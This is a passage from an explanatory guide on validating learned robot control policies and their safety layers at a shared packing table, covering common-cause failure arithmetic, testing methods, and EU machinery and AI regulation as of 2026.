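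A warning also has to arrive early enough for the robot to stop. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested three general-purpose models on 34,912 labelled moments from recordings of mobile robots, many of them moving among people. Qwen was best at classifying situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several set-ups. The robots did not act on the warnings. A team choosing a monitor for the packing table should count only warnings that leave the arms the 0.4 seconds they need to stop.

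### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose the packing policy mishandles 1 per cent of entries, and the safety layer fails to prevent contact in 0.1 per cent. With 80,000 entries a year, the expected number of contacts is

80,000 × P(policy fails) × P(layer fails, given that the policy fails).

If the policy and the layer fail independently, the last factor is 0.1 per cent, and the result is 0.8 contacts a year. If both rely on the same assumption, such as that people's hands are bare, and the layer fails in 10 per cent of the policy's failures, the result is 80 contacts a year.

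A separate test of each component may not reveal which case applies. The table shows the expected number of entries of each kind in a year:

| | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and layer both fail | 0.8 | 80 |
| Only the policy fails | 799.2 | 720 |
| Only the layer fails | 79.2 | 0 |
| Neither fails | 79,120.8 | 79,200 |

In both columns, the policy fails 800 times and the layer 80 times. A tester who measured them separately would get failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent either way. If the tester then multiplied those rates, they would approve a robot that hits somebody about once every three shifts.

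### Testing for shared causes

The team can start by listing what each component depends on: sensors, power supply, processor, clock, calibration, training data, object classes, and the people who wrote its specification. Anything on both lists is a possible shared cause of failure. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* used the same external camera to supply images to the policy and the filter on its real arm. If that camera froze while the table was empty, neither would have a current external view of a hand that entered later.

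Physical causes are easy to test. The team freezes, covers, delays or unplugs one shared item at a time, sends in a dummy hand and checks whether the layer still stops the arms. Covering the policy's cameras should not affect a scanner with its own wiring.

Gaps in data and mistaken assumptions need a different test, because nothing breaks. The team collects the entries in which the policy failed during the paired tests, the simulation search and the trials with the moving dummy, then recreates each one on the real table with the safety layer on. If the policy does not fail again, the team can replay the arm movements from the failed run. The layer's failure rate in these trials is the last factor in the formula.

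This test needs far fewer trials than testing the whole robot, because it skips the 99 per cent of entries in which the policy acts correctly. If the layer prevents contact in 300 different policy failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 per cent, so there could still be up to eight contacts a year. Supporting a limit of one contact a year would take about 2,400 policy failures, compared with 240,000 ordinary entries when testing the whole robot. The failures must represent those that occur at work, though, and replaying the same dark-glove failure 300 times provides little more evidence than replaying it once.

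If the layer fails together with the policy, the team needs to add a component, such as joint sensors, that fails for different reasons.

### Whether AI may carry a safety function

A component carries a safety function if its failure would put people in danger. Whether a learned component should carry one is disputed, and EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues against it. There are good reasons for this view. A learned person detector is harder to test than a scanner, its responses can change with retraining, and it may have the same gaps in its data as the policy it is supposed to check.

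The case for learned safety functions is that fences and scanners that stop a robot for any object keep it from much of the work it could do. Agility's earlier Digit humanoids had to work behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes the new Digit 5, which uses AI and new sensors to recognise when people are near and can then stop or sit down. An Agility executive says a warehouse cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. According to Mint, Nvidia has announced a system that interprets sensor data about hazards and determines whether a humanoid must stop or can carry on. Fort Robotics makes controllers that relay a person's location and pose, so that the robot can respond in ways other than stopping.

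The need is real, but there is little published evidence. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, but the fleet's earlier models needed barriers. Even if the robots had spent every hour next to people without a dangerous failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be one in about 22,000 hours, far above the limit of one in a million hours for performance level d. In Nvidia's design, the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange data often, according to the company's robotics director, and each connection between them is another way for one error to affect both.

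Much of the disagreement is about whether the learned component may only add stops or may also cancel them. Suppose a person detector at the packing table can stop the arms but can't override the scanner. If it misses a hand, the scanner still protects the worker as before, and if it raises a false alarm, the robot loses a few seconds. A team can accept such a detector on modest evidence. If the detector can also make the scanner ignore an object because it looks like a box, a single mistake removes that protection. This second use is commercially attractive because it lets the robot keep working, but it needs the same quality of evidence as any other safety function. No experiment described so far comes close to providing that evidence for a learned detector at a shared table.

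### The law and the standards in October 2026

ISO 10218:2025 is a standard, so a manufacturer has to follow it only where a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. It is still the most useful reference for an industrial arm because it calls for validating the finished application. A new version of the policy changes that application even if the arm, gripper and table stay the same.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will apply from January 2027. Its Annex I covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and an outside body must assess them. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* identifies the treatment of self-evolving systems as the decisive point for machinery. It is debatable whether the phrase covers a network that stops learning before delivery, as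 the packing policy does, so the maker should settle this with an assessment body early. The maker should also decide whether to claim that the policy protects the worker by retreating, because the policy would then have a safety function. The maker's case is much simpler if a conventional scanner provides the protection.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both this law and the EU's AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's Annex I where the product's own safety law takes precedence. Lawmakers made the change because applying both laws might lead to overlaps, according to a passage quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that manufacturers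 therefore do not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

Industry welcomed the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that it saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as data governance. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the regulation. The same reform postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, so machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission is late or its safeguards are weaker. In the meantime, a buyer can't assume the law has required anyone to examine a robot's training data.

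Social Europe also gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. Nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because the machine kept no record. A buyer can ask for a log that would make this diagnosis possible, whether or not the law requires one.

No standard yet deals with falls by two-legged robots, but an ISO panel expects to publish one by mid-2028, according to Mint. Until then, each maker has to justify its own solution. Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself.

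### The release file

The release file gathers the evidence for one robot, at one site, running one version of the policy. Someone who wasn't involved in the tests should be able to see from it why the team approved the robot and what would invalidate the approval. For the packing robot, it might contain entries like these:

| Part of the file | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption register | Version 7, with checksums of the policy and the safety settings |
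| Results for each assumption | Dark gloves: 300 entries with six kinds of glove, 4 policy failures, no contacts with the layer on |
| Remaining risk | Policy fails in 1 per cent of entries; the layer prevented contact in 300 of 300 such failures, so up to 8 contacts a year remain possible |
| Conditions of use | One trained adult at the front; six approved gloves; no blades among the goods; arms at no more than 0.5 metres a second |
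| Reasons to retest | Retraining, a new site, a moved camera, changed safety settings |

The team should report the remaining risk as an upper limit, alongside the worst likely injury. Eight contacts a year may be tolerable if the team has measured every one as a light touch within the force and pressure limits, but not if one could drive a blade into a hand. In that case, the team can remove blades from the goods, slow the robot or put up a fence, then recalculate the risk. The team should not release the robot if any row in the most serious class has no result, however good the other results are.

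The file should also record who enforces each condition of use. For blades, it should record who stops the warehouse software from sending a box cutter to the table and how the team checked that the block works.

Different changes call for different tests:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Any response of the policy, and the list of entries it mishandles | All tests of the policy, then the layer's test on the new failures |
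| New site | Clothing, light, layout, passers-by and how often each situation occurs | Detection tests with the site's own staff, zone checks, interviews, the weighted contact rate |
| New or moved camera | What the policy sees, and what the layer sees if it uses the camera | Visibility, delay and frozen-image tests, then the paired tests |
| New safety settings or filter | Stopping time, and the positions an intervention leads to | Stopping and force measurements, then the paired tests with the layer on |

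Retraining the policy can invalidate the safety layer's test results even if the layer itself is unchanged. The old test showed that the layer prevented contact in the entries the old policy mishandled. If the new policy handles dark gloves well but fails behind raised lids, where the scanner also has no view, the robot may be more dangerous even though the policy fails less often overall.

Changes that only make the software faster also belong on the list. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering* shortened π0.5's calculations so that it could run on a small computer. This made no significant difference to task success around a moving object when the filter was off, but with the filter on, task success fell by 4.2 percentage points, while collisions hardly changed. A regression test of the policy alone would have missed the drop.

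Once the robot is at work, the safety layer's interventions provide a running check on the file. If the policy mishandles 1 per cent of the 320 entries in a shift, the layer should intervene about three times. The site should log every intervention with its images and compare the count with the prediction. Ten in a shift would suggest that the work or the policy has changed. A week with none should also be investigated, since the layer may have stopped detecting people. Pushing a dummy hand into zone 2 at the start of each shift would show within a minute whether the layer still detects people.
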